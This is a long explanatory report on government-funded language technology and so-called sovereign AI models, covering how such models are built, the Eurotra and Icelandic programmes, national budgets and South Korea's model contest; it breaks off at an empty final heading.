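# State language technology programmes and sovereign AI models

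## What a sovereign language model is and how it is built

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest ones. Since 2023, many other governments have begun paying for their own models, usually in their national languages, and calling them sovereign. Their motives overlap, but *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) sorts the policy case into security, economic value, fit with local language and law, and influence over international rules. States have funded language technology since the 1950s, when they began paying for research on machine translation.

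### State-directed programmes and sovereign models

A state-directed programme is a language technology effort for which a government sets the goals or funding, or chooses the builders. The government need not do the work itself, and ministries rarely train models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments whose authors include builders of the Singaporean and Swiss national models, uses "government" to cover ministries, state-backed research bodies, and private firms over which the state has enough leverage to put national objectives first.

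Taiwan and South Korea have taken different approaches to building sovereign models. In 2023 Taiwan launched a $7.4 million project for a model named TAIDE. Its builders further trained Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, on Taiwanese government and media data. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, reports that one aim was to counter Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist" values. In South Korea, the telecoms company SK Telecom leads the consortium behind a model named A.X K1 and bought the chips itself. The science ministry funds the wider project and wants models that are not derived from foreign ones.

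Nobody has settled what makes such a model "sovereign". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, looked for an accepted definition in the academic literature and found none. They then read policy reports, industry memos and interviews to see how people use the term, and arrived at a working definition with three parts:

- Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public money.
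- The training data come from local sources, or the builders select them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
- The model's backers present it, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant and mainly English-centred models.

Each part of the definition is looser than it looks. The word "typically" in the first part lets in models with no clear state role, and Chae and colleagues include one from the French firm Mistral AI and one from China's Alibaba. Models from government programmes meet a stricter test because they also have state backing. On local data, Chae and colleagues count a Thai and a Swedish model that both start from Llama 3, whose training text was more than nine-tenths English, with local material added later. The third part concerns how a model is presented, which a vendor can choose. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026)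 points out that the American chip maker NVIDIA has put the label "sovereign-ai" on its own fine-tuned multilingual models.

Other definitions are less strict. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model made by adding Welsh to an existing foreign one, defines sovereign models as those "developed or adapted under national oversight", with no requirement for local data. In July 2026, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues still found the concept "systematically underspecified" in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

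### How many projects there are

The most thorough count of sovereign AI projects comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Its index listed 184 projects in 67 countries in mid-2026, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). In 2023, only 16 governments had such a project. Forty percent of the 67 countries back only one project.

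Most sovereign AI projects build infrastructure rather than language models. In CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59 percent of projects are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 percent (about 60 projects) are models and 9 percent are data sets. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it made up 80 percent of the 41 projects that governments added in the first half of 2026, while data sets made up only 5 percent.

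The CNAS index counts a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests, and puts material public investment into domestic computing, models or data. Projects count equally regardless of size, so a grant of about $4.2 million for computing at the University of Cape Town and a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi each count once. A project that spans two categories counts in both. The index begins in 2023, which leaves out decades of earlier state work on language technology. It also covers only governments outside the United States and China, so Alibaba's model, which Chae and colleagues consider sovereign, appears only as a foundation on which other countries build.

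### The steps of building a model

A language model goes through seven steps: text collection, tokenizer construction, pre-training, continued pre-training, post-training, testing and release. A government that trains a model from scratch carries out the early steps itself, while one that starts from a foreign model accepts the original developer's results from those steps.

Building a sovereign model starts with collecting text. Apertus, released in 2025 by Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the text covers 1,811 languages and that about 40 percent of it is not in English. A government can decide whose text to use and on what terms. The Swiss team excluded every website whose owner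 had told AI crawlers to stay away by January 2025, including copies collected before the owner objected. It also filtered out personal information and toxic content. The amount of text available in each language is outside a government's control. The multilingual part of Apertus's data came from FineWeb-2, a public web collection, which has few pages in languages that are rare on the web.

The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens. The usual kind starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur most often in a sample, until its vocabulary reaches a fixed size, which is 131,072 entries for Apertus. Words from common languages end up whole in the vocabulary, while words from rarer languages are split into fragments. A sentence in a rarer language therefore takes more tokens, which requires more computing and fills more of the limited stretch of text the model can process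 at once. The Swiss trained their model from scratch but adapted its tokenizer from Mistral, after comparing the tokenizers of four foreign models on 55 languages and finding that Mistral's had the most even token counts across them. A project that starts from a finished model normally keeps that model's tokenizer. SEA-LION is Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and the version that AI Singapore built on Llama has the same vocabulary size as Llama 3, 128,000 tokens.

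Pre-training is the longest and most expensive step. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average penalty. The Swiss team left about 2 percent of tokens out of the penalty calculation, which makes it hard for the model to memorise any passage.

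Training the larger of the two Apertus models, which has 70 billion weights, took up to 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs), the specialised chips used for this work, and about 6 million hours of GPU time. A government that pays for this step can decide the model's size and design, the order in which it is trained on different kinds of text, and the share each language gets. It still relies on technology made by others. Apertus's training code extends an NVIDIA program, and NVIDIA supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Published cost figures also mislead planners because they usually cover only the final run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing for a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

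Most countries avoid the expense by continuing the pre-training of somebody else's model on text in their own language. The SEA-LION model with 70 billion weights was trained on about 200 billion further tokens of regional text, little more than 1 percent of the roughly 15.6 trillion already used for the Llama 3 family it came from. All of SEA-LION's own training took about 76,000 GPU hours, also little more than 1 percent of the Apertus figure. The government chooses the base model, the national text and how much of that text to use, but it inherits the tokenizer, the design, the licence terms and whatever the base model learned from text that its makers selected and, as a rule, have not published. A model trained heavily on new material can also lose abilities it had before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

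After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Builders first train it on example requests with good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. This training shapes the model's tone, its opinions on disputed matters and which requests it refuses. A state, or whoever works for it, can write norms into a model most directly at this stage. The Apertus team handled controversial topics separately from ordinary ones and drew up a Swiss AI Charter as a guide. Good example answers are scarce in small languages, so builders fill the gap with foreign ones. SEA-LION's builders used 12.3 million example pairs in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages. A programme that starts from a model already post-trained abroad also inherits the behaviour that model's makers preferred.

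Testing costs little compared with the earlier steps, and a government that pays for new tests can decide what they cover. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which a model is scored. Existing benchmarks mostly reflect the languages and school subjects of the countries that wrote them. AI Singapore found nothing good enough for Lao or Khmer and had to write its own test suite, and the Swiss added a set of questions about Switzerland. Lu and colleagues warn against using another language model to mark the answers, because in a language that models handle badly, the marking model is no more reliable than the one being tested.

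The last decision is whether to keep the model on government servers, sell access, or publish the weights, which cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counted 43 of the 50 model projects then in the CNAS index that had released their weights in some form or announced that they would. Only three were clearly closed, including Oman's Moein, which is for internal government use. Apertus went further than most by also releasing its training code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model, so that outsiders can audit how it was made. A project that began with foreign weights generally passes on the licence of its base model.

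### Speaking a language, knowing a country, sharing its values

Advocates of sovereign models tend to combine language, law and norms into one promise, though a model can do well on one of the three and badly on another. Tanner and colleagues record the policy aim that models should reflect "local language, law, and norms". Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

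The Italian-speaking Swiss canton of Ticino has adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents. A good Italian translation of a letter from the tax office, for example, requires vocabulary, grammar and a feel for official style, but almost no information about Ticino.

To test knowledge, Chae and colleagues asked their models in Korean which of Dano, Chilseok, Hansik and Chuseok was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea for some five centuries. The answer is Chilseok in any language, so a model could get it right with clumsy Korean or wrong with fluent Korean.

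The third question cannot be graded against an answer key. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) presents AraBehave, a set of 1,623 Arabic prompts assembled at a Qatari research institute. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated each reply by how far it respected norms that Arab societies widely recognise. In one prompt, a user who has taken pictures at a wedding asks how best to post them online. A reply about picture quality and the choice of app might be in faultless Arabic and contain no error, yet still strike many of these raters as improper if it never raised whether the women in the pictures would want strangers to see them.

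Knowledge and values are easy to confuse when the knowledge is about norms. Chae and colleagues also asked for advice on Thai etiquette on behalf of a business traveller who had heard that Thais regard some parts of the body as sacred and others as unclean. A model can describe this custom correctly without following it in its other answers. The question concerns values only when the norm shapes an answer to somebody who never mentioned it, as with the wedding photos.

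Research supports treating fluency, factual knowledge and stance separately. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that a model with better command of a language does not necessarily give answers closer to its speakers' values. Altinisik and colleagues traced low marks for the best general-purpose models mainly to their stance, and low marks for the best Arabic model mainly to factual and scriptural errors. Improving fluency and factual knowledge depends heavily on the amount of pre-training text and the size of the model, whereas a one-sentence instruction was enough to change a foreign model's stance.

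Values are also the only part of the promise on which a country may have no agreed answer. On the most contested prompts, the Arab raters split between the lowest and highest marks, and both sides gave coherent reasons.

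## What Eurotra and Iceland's programme set out to do and delivered

Most sovereign models are only a few years old, so it is too soon to say what their governments got for the money. Two earlier state-directed programmes have finished. Eurotra, the European Community's machine translation programme, ran from 1982 to 1992, and a five-year Icelandic programme ended in 2023. Both tried to give small languages the technology that large ones had, though neither set out to build a large language model. Several people who ran or reviewed the programmes have published accounts of their cost and results.

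### What the ALPAC report did to funding

In the 1970s, anyone who asked a government to fund machine translation had to answer the November 1966 report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded such research for about ten years when they set up the committee to assess it. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee agreed at the outset that a government might support the research either as science or as a way to save money, but then judged machine translation on savings alone. It also considered only the needs of American officials and scientists who wanted to read Russian.

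The case was weak on those terms. The committee found more translators than work. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee assumed that people needed twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation, and calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw little difference, but the committee quoted at length one who had saved no time.

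Substantial American funding then stopped for some twenty years, though Hutchins thinks people exaggerate parts of the story. The committee put past government spending at $20 million, but Hutchins estimates $12–13 million, because the total included computer equipment and linguistics that had little to do with translation. Several university projects had closed before the report came out, and two carried on into the 1970s. The committee also favoured more work on dictionaries and other aids for human translators. The report still did damage in Europe. Sergei Perschke, the European Commission official in charge of Eurotra, partly blamed it in *EUROTRA* (1987) for the Commission's failed attempts to start a new translation project at its own research centre.

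### Eurotra's goal, budget and design

The Commission, the executive of what was then the European Community, had to publish legal acts in every official language and had built up one of the world's largest translation services to do so. In 1975 it bought a licence for SYSTRAN, an American system that grew out of one of the projects ALPAC had criticised, and paid to extend it to more languages. According to Rolling in *The Emergence of MT in Europe*, university linguists attacked the purchase because Europe had plenty of linguistic knowledge of its own, and the Commission supported Eurotra to give them a chance. Perschke also justified Eurotra on technical grounds, because SYSTRAN used old technology and nobody had a successor to it.

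The Council of Ministers adopted Eurotra in November 1982. The aim was to build a prototype that could translate between all the Community's official languages in one limited subject, with a vocabulary of 20,000 entries, and that industry could turn into a product. The plan allowed five and a half years and 16 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) of Community money. Member states were to add about 10 million.

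The final bill was at least twice as high. Arnold and Sadler (1992), in *EUROTRA*, put the budget for 1985 to 1990 at about 44 million ECU, around half of it from the Community. They expected the Community to spend about 10 million more in 1991 and 1992. The total of roughly 54 million excludes any spending before 1985 and the member states' share for 1991 and 1992. These figures are budgets, not audited accounts. The total was still small compared with the roughly 1,600 million ECU that the Community put into ESPRIT, its information technology programme, between 1987 and 1992.

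The linguists' design followed from the number of languages. Nine languages make 72 directions of translation, and a separate system for each would have been unmanageable. Eurotra therefore split translation into three steps:

- Analysis turns a sentence into an abstract structure, with the main verb at the centre and the other parts attached to it. It strips out word order, auxiliary verbs and passive forms and records what they meant.
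- Transfer replaces the words in that structure with words of the other language.
- Synthesis turns the new structure into a normal sentence.

Each language needs only one analysis module and one synthesis module, whatever the other language is. Transfer still needs 72 modules, so the linguists tried to make each one as small as possible, ideally little more than a bilingual word list. But some verbs can't be translated word for word. In Dutch one "closes" an agreement (*een overeenkomst sluiten*), and the verb has almost no meaning of its own. A plain word list would produce bad English, so the abstract structure has to mark such verbs in a way that every language group can use.

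Every group had to accept the same theory of what the abstract structure should contain. In a 1989 paper also titled *EUROTRA*, Perschke admitted that much of the effort in the first two phases had gone into agreeing on this framework.

### Equal treatment of languages

From the 1970s, the plan for Eurotra included a commitment to treat all European languages equally. Every official language got its own research group, usually at a university, and work on all of them went ahead together instead of starting with the pairs for which the Commission's translators had the most work. Arnold and Sadler, who worked on the programme at the University of Essex, saw two aims behind it: building a working prototype and spreading expertise to every member state. Equal treatment helped spread expertise but made the prototype harder to build.

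The Commission had to sign a contract with each government, which delayed the start of Eurotra's main work until the autumn of 1985. The first country joined two and a half years before the last. When Spain and Portugal entered the Community in 1986, their languages raised the number of translation directions from 42 to 72. Only three groups fully met the February 1987 deadline for a small prototype with 500 words. By 1989 the dictionaries held 5,000 to 6,000 entries on average, against a goal of 20,000 by the end of 1990. When the programme ended, translation modules existed for about half of the language pairs.

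### Why Eurotra produced no usable system

In *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason; the EUROTRA Experience*, Oakley judged the programme by the wording of the Council's decision, which called for an operational prototype. He found that nobody had built one and that the researchers had decided early on that their job was research. Rolling was harsher, writing that Eurotra cost more than adapting SYSTRAN and never even produced an experimental system that could be evaluated.

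That last claim is overstated. The researchers built one main prototype and three smaller ones and demonstrated them in various places. According to Arnold and Sadler, the main one usually translated correctly when it produced anything, but it was slow and had a small vocabulary. Rolling also wrongly dates the programme's approval to 1987, five years after the actual date. His point about evaluation is better supported, since Oakley also found that almost nobody had measured how well the prototypes performed.

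The comparison with SYSTRAN is harder to settle because Rolling calls the adapted system highly successful but gives no figures. Oakley agreed that it did its job and credited the years of work the Commission had put into its dictionaries. But SYSTRAN was so poorly engineered that nobody could separate those dictionaries from the supplier's software and use them elsewhere, so the Commission could not reuse much of what it had paid for.

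Oakley traced Eurotra's failure to the choice of participants. Governments named institutes they already funded, and few of the officials in charge had worked in industry. He thought a good software company, advised by academics, could have built a system that translated no better than SYSTRAN but was far better engineered and had a dictionary others could reuse. He also thought the programme should have built tools for human translators, as ALPAC had advised nearly three decades earlier. By his rough estimate, such tools might have saved the Commission 50 million ECU a year, almost as much as Eurotra cost in total. That figure is a guess, based on saving 500 posts at 100,000 ECU each. He also complained that Eurotra collected no large bodies of text and built few dictionaries because grammar was more glamorous work.

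Arnold and Sadler, who worked on Eurotra, reported that researchers had to drop promising ideas to meet the schedule, while the people writing grammars and dictionaries had to use software that was still experimental. Nobody had worked out an adequate theory of the dictionary, so it was unclear how much of the dictionary work could be reused.

### What Eurotra left behind

The best defence of Eurotra is that it built a research community. More than 200 researchers worked on it at its peak, according to Maegaard's *EUROTRA, History and Results*, and some countries had essentially no computational linguistics before it. In the early days, specialists from different countries failed to understand each other so often that they had an abbreviation for the problem, "dtsb", for "different training and scientific background". Oakley, who severely criticised the programme for not delivering a product,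 still called the new research community its major achievement. He added that involving national governments had caused the long delay, but had also led several of them to take an interest in their own languages for the first time.

Eurotra led to one practical system, PaTrans, which translated English chemical patents into Danish. The Danish Center for Sprogteknologi, Maegaard's institute, used Eurotra's technology to build it for Lingtech, a patent translation company that had used it since May 1994. Maegaard reported savings of 60 to 75 percent of translator costs. The figure comes from an interested party, since her institute built the system, but Lingtech was a paying customer and used PaTrans every day.

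PaTrans also avoided most of Eurotra's difficulties. It translated one kind of text in one direction, with a general dictionary of only about 6,000 entries, and Lingtech added the technical terms. When the grammar could not handle a sentence, the program printed whatever it had produced and marked the passage for a human to repair.

A panel under André Danzin assessed Eurotra in 1990 and recommended a broader programme for language research. Its evaluation helped to shape later funding, as ALPAC's had in the United States, but with a different result. The Community set up a funding line of about 22 million ECU for the broader programme, followed by a successor line. These programmes supported tools and shared dictionaries as well as applications. The Commission largely stopped paying for complete translation systems and told member states to look after their own languages.

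### NL-Translex: buying Dutch from a supplier

The Dutch-speaking governments responded by seeking a supplier of machine translation between Dutch and both English and French. Their joint body for language policy, the Dutch Language Union, failed to get the Commission to join a project in 1995, but won 450,000 euros from a new Community programme in 1998. After a public tender, it chose Systran, the company behind the system that Eurotra's supporters had wanted to replace.

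*Machine Translation for Dutch*, by Goetschalckx, Cucchiarini and Van Hoorde, describes NL-Translex, a project with a budget of 2.4 million euros. Systran paid 49 percent, the Dutch-speaking public bodies 32 percent and the European Union 19 percent. The buyers looked for a supplier that would give free licences to public administrations throughout the EU, accept EU ownership or co-ownership of the new components, and maintain them at its own expense. They also asked for dictionaries that could be separated from the translation program, which the Commission's SYSTRAN lacked. Systran kept the commercial market. Dutch and Flemish ministries supplied word lists, texts and people to test the output.

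The buyers also gave up on perfect translation and asked only that correcting machine output take less effort than translating from scratch. On their assumptions of 200,000 pages a year at 40 euros each, cutting costs by 5 percent would save 400,000 euros a year and pay back the budget in six years. To check, they planned to time translators with and without the system and have experts judge the results without knowing how each text had been made. The plan was well designed, but Goetschalckx and colleagues wrote in January 2001, six months into the two years of development, too early to report whether it worked.

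### Iceland's five-year programme

Iceland has about 400,000 people, too few for most software companies to support Icelandic. A European survey in 2012 gave the language the lowest score in all four areas of language technology it covered. After the results reached parliament, it voted unanimously in 2014 for a long-term plan, which three experts delivered in June 2017. The goal was to make Icelandic usable wherever people communicate with or through computers.

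*Language Technology News*, a talk from autumn 2019, estimated the cost of Iceland's programme at about 20.2 million euros. Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason and colleagues (2020), in *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023*, estimated a lower cost, about 14 million euros plus 3.6 million expected from industry. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, in *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), reported that the state paid 1,713 million krónur directly from 2018 to 2022 and about 542 million through a competitive research fund. The total is roughly 16 million euros at the exchange rates of those years.

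The ministry handed management of the programme to Almannarómur, a private foundation, which held a European tender and signed a contract with a consortium of nine members. These included universities, four private companies, the national broadcaster and the Association of the Visually Impaired, whose members depend on speech technology. Three foreign experts reviewed progress reports before Almannarómur paid for the work. The consortium included users from the start, which Oakley had found lacking in Eurotra.

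The planners had studied similar programmes abroad, above all Estonia's. There, researchers had applied for grants in open competition, which left gaps in coverage, and they often cared more about prototypes than about stable software. Iceland fixed its list of core projects in advance. Most of what each had produced by 2022 or so appears in Rögnvaldsson (2023), in *Language Report Icelandic*:

- **Language resources.** The main text collection, the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, doubled from 1.3 billion to almost 2.7 billion running words. A database of word endings covered about 305,000 words and 6.2 million forms, which matters in a language that inflects nouns, adjectives and verbs heavily.
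- **Speech recognition.** Some 28,000 people, equal to about 7 percent of the population, recorded 2.85 million sentences through a public website. Developers had shown a prototype recogniser.
- **Speech synthesis.** Eight speakers recorded more than 200 hours of speech for new voices, and a prototype existed here too.
- **Machine translation.** The company Miðeind offered a pilot service between English and Icelandic.
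- **Spelling and grammar checking.** The developers produced tools for correcting text, though specialised grammar checking was still missing.

Nearly all of this is free to download, mostly under licences that allow commercial use. The programme compromised with the Writers' Union to get books into the text collection. It breaks manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them and normally leaves out the author's name.

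Rögnvaldsson, who helped plan the programme, wrote that it had revolutionised the situation but that Icelandic still had few language resources compared with most official European languages. It lacked collections of spoken conversation and of text paired with translations in languages other than English, such as Polish, and it had no tools for summarising text or answering questions. A single large language model can now do much of this work. The ministry conceded in 2024 that the earlier plan had far underestimated these models.

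The ministry also reported that a planned fund to help companies put the new tools into products "never materialised". Researchers received nearly all the money from the competitive fund. Almannarómur had a single employee on the programme, and nobody had clear responsibility for telling businesses what existed. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), which the ministry published six months later to recommend its methods to other countries, describes a matching fund for companies as if it had worked. The earlier document is more credible, because in it the ministry admitted a failure it had every reason to hide.

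Quality was also difficult to measure, according to the ministry, because many of the tools had no solid test data. Eurotra had the same weakness when it ended thirty years earlier.

### Getting Icelandic into other people's products

The second programme, for 2024 to 2026, shifted the emphasis from building tools to using them. A steering group proposed at least 100 million krónur a year for core projects, 60 million for companies and others using the tools, and 40 million for maintenance, less in total than the state had been spending. A section of the plan covers foreign technology companies, because Icelanders use phones, browsers and chatbots made abroad and the steering group thought the future of the language depended on those products supporting it. Iceland cannot make Google or Apple add Icelandic through laws or spending, so the group advised making it easier for them by keeping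 everything under open licences, preparing test data and sending delegations.

This approach has had mixed results. Microsoft released two Icelandic voices and a speech recogniser in 2022, and one of its team leaders confirmed that the recogniser used the programme's open data. Google had offered Icelandic speech recognition since 2012, long before the programme, and has not said whether it has since used the programme's results. Some other companies declined to support Icelandic or have yet to add it.

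Icelandic officials most often cite the country's work with OpenAI. In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to the United States and met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI then chose Icelandic as the first language besides English for special training of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, Miðeind recruited 40 volunteers, who gave GPT-4 prompts and received four answers to each. They picked the best answer and edited it into an ideal one, and OpenAI used the results to train the model further.

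Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still could not write grammatical Icelandic. OpenAI credits the later improvement to the new method, which it says brings results with just 100 examples. But GPT-4 was also a much stronger model to begin with, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect. GPT-4's Icelandic still needed a lot of correction after the first round. When asked whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outdoors in prams, it correctly said yes and explained why, but made several grammatical mistakes.

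The collaboration then moved from example answers to bulk text. By September 2024 Iceland had made over 4 billion words available to OpenAI, along with benchmarks for Icelandic. According to *The Icelandic Approach*, OpenAI used the text in GPT-4 Turbo and every model since. Miðeind also reported that the models handled rare letters badly and cut Icelandic words into too many pieces. The ministry says this exchange helped OpenAI give GPT-4o a larger and more multilingual vocabulary.

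Scores on Miðeind's benchmarks improved gradually with each release. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the Icelandic data, since each release was also better in general and neither the ministry nor OpenAI compares it with a version trained without that data. The Dutch Language Union asked for ownership, free licences and a test of the result, but the ministry's accounts mention no such conditions for OpenAI, which keeps the weights and decides what goes into the next model. In return, Icelanders got good support for their language in one of the world's most popular chatbots, for far less than the cost of training a comparably strong model.

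Iceland has relied on others besides OpenAI. In November 2023 the University of Iceland and Miðeind won a share of a large EU grant to help build a model for the Germanic languages. Microsoft has since given about 6 million krónur to a project of the University of Iceland and Almannarómur.

By 2026 the debate had turned to sovereignty. In March the culture minister, Logi Einarsson, defined it as a nation's ability to develop, host and influence AI technology. Supplying text to OpenAI meets that definition only in part. Arnþórsson (2026), in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* ("Public data are a national resource"), called on the state to make its own language model. A month later Hafsteinn Einarsson (2026) argued in *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* that Iceland does not need to buy its AI sovereignty from abroad. *Iceland's AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services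 at the Centre* (All Things Nordic, 2026) reported that a government-appointed expert group presented 69 proposals on AI in October, with Icelandic language technology among the main subjects. Ties with OpenAI meanwhile grew closer. Teige (2026), in *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense*, reported the government's announcement on 4 November that two state agencies had received access to a restricted OpenAI model for cyber defence.

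## How states set goals, spend the money and choose the builders

States give very different reasons for funding language technology, though they often use the same word, "sovereign", and each reason leads to a different product. Iceland could accept an American company owning the model because it mainly wanted to keep Icelandic in use on computers, but a government that wants independence from American companies could not.

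### Goals and the products they lead to

Governments that mainly want to keep a language in digital use pay for language resources, such as dictionaries and text collections, that any developer can use. Much of this work is recent. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, notes that Estonia completed its etymological dictionary only in 2013 and Slovakia in 2016. The Slovak government has paid for a national text corpus since 2002, though.

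A state that wants independence from foreign suppliers needs a model that its own institutions can run and change. In December 2023 Singapore cited a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs", according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. In February 2026 delegates from over 100 countries met in Bangkok and declared that nations needed to own the creation of models for the models to reflect their "languages, cultures, and values". The worry about supply is reasonable. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) point out that the US government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models, and they expect access to the strongest models to tighten further. Singapore's builders met the goal by further training foreign open-weight models, while South Korea insisted on training from scratch.

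A single very strong model may be the wrong product for a state that wants to help industry. Companies need models they can adapt to their own work, sell and afford to run. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September 2026 that industry needs AI optimised for each field in cost, speed and security. Open licences also suit this aim, because a company can't build a business on a model whose terms forbid commercial use.

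Some governments want their language technology programmes to give them influence abroad. Kayser-Bril reports that Spain's build-up of language resources explicitly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America. He suspects a domestic motive too, since the plan also covers Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan and may let Madrid outdo regional governments that lean towards independence. A programme that seeks influence abroad has to produce text and tools that suit people in other countries. Singapore's SEA-LION already does this to some extent, because Indonesian developers built their own model, Sahabat-AI, on it. Latin America has its own project, Latam-GPT, which 60 institutions from 15 countries are building.

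For public services, the product is usually a narrow assistant, and nobody needs to train a national model to make one. Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025), in *Sovereign Large Language Models*, a survey written to advise Ukraine, collected examples:

- Albania put out a tender worth about 2.6 million euros for AI to help turn European Union law into Albanian law.
- North Macedonia has an assistant that answers questions about state aid.
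- Dutch developers are working on one that gathers material for replies to the more than 3,000 questions that parliament receives each year.

South Korea is planning a free assistant for all residents and chose the assistant's builders separately from those of its national model, according to Telecompaper's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortia selected for national 'AI for All' project*.

Most large programmes combine several of these goals. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's national AI programme, aims for models that address the country's "unique technological, linguistic and societal requirements", according to an official statement reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The statement accompanied the launch on 26 November 2026 of Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator that one of the mission's first four selected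 teams trained from scratch in India. The team's most distinctive contribution, which follows from the linguistic goal, is a mapping of 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. It is designed to cut the number of tokens that Indian text takes up, and it lets a model use what it learns from one script when it reads another. The team reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer needs for Indian text, and results 5 to 8 percent better in Indian languages for the same amount of computing.

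### Budgets on one scale

The largest programmes cost thousands of times as much per year as the smallest. The table converts each budget to euros at approximate exchange rates.

| Country | What the money is for | Sum | Euros a year | Euros a year per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | National text corpus | About €30,000 a year since 2002 | 0.03 million | Under 0.01 |
| Estonia | Language resources | Close to €1 million a year | 1 million | 0.70 |
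| Iceland | Language technology programme | About €16 million, 2018–2022 | 3 million | 8 |
| Lithuania | Language resources | Almost €10 million a year | 10 million | 3.40 |
| South Korea | Contest for a national model | About $350 million, 2025–2027 | 120 million | 2.30 |
| Spain | Plan for the languages of Spain | €1 billion over five years from 2022 | 200 million | 4 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion, announced in 2024 | 220 million | 0.15 |

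Only the Icelandic figure comes from a government's own account of what it paid. Kayser-Bril reports what the Slovak, Estonian, Lithuanian and Spanish governments allocate or invest. Bondarenko and colleagues give the Indian sum and Kan and colleagues the Korean one, but neither reports how much of the money the builders have received. The yearly figure for India is based on the assumption that the government will spread the money over five years, as Spain planned to.

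Spain's plan allocates about as much per day as the Slovak corpus receives in 18 years. Kayser-Bril calls Spain the largest investor relative to its state budget. Per resident, though, Iceland paid about twice what Spain has promised. Small countries have to pay more per resident for the same tools because a corpus or a speech recogniser costs about the same to build however many people speak the language.

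The sums also cover different things. Slovakia's money pays for one collection of texts, while India's funds a whole AI programme in which language models are one part. Headline figures often don't show this. Bondarenko and colleagues report that Brazil committed $4.2 billion to AI, of which $200 million, less than 5 percent, was for a national language model. They also put the Bulgarian government's investment in its model, BgGPT, at $100 million, but they list it under Belgium, so the figure needs checking against a Bulgarian source.

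### South Korea's contest

South Korea has the fullest public record of how a government chose its builders. In June 2025 the science ministry announced a project to develop a "foundation model", a general model that others can adapt to particular uses. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry planned to start with five teams, drop one about every six months, and give the last two extra support throughout 2027.

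Fifteen consortia applied and ten passed the document review. In August 2025 the ministry picked five, led by the internet company Naver's cloud business, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI (the game company NCSOFT's AI business) and the startup Upstage. The judges looked at technical ability, goals, strategy and expected effects on the wider economy, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. All five promised to train their models from scratch and release them on terms that allow commercial use.

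The ministry supported the teams with chips, data and money for recruitment. It rented the equivalent of about 3,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three to use. It promised each of the five teams 2.8 billion won for data, plus a shared pool of text worth 10 billion won and broadcast video worth 20 billion, for a total of 44 billion won, or about $33 million. Kan and colleagues put the government's spending on data at about $45 million, which is hard to reconcile with that total. The ministry also offered each team about $1.4 million to hire researchers from abroad, but only Upstage used it.

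In January 2026 the ministry made its first cut, eliminating NC AI for having the lowest score and disqualifying Naver for using components from a foreign model. With two teams gone instead of one, the ministry held an extra selection and added Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people that was about a year old and had raised $17 million.

### The scores of August 2026

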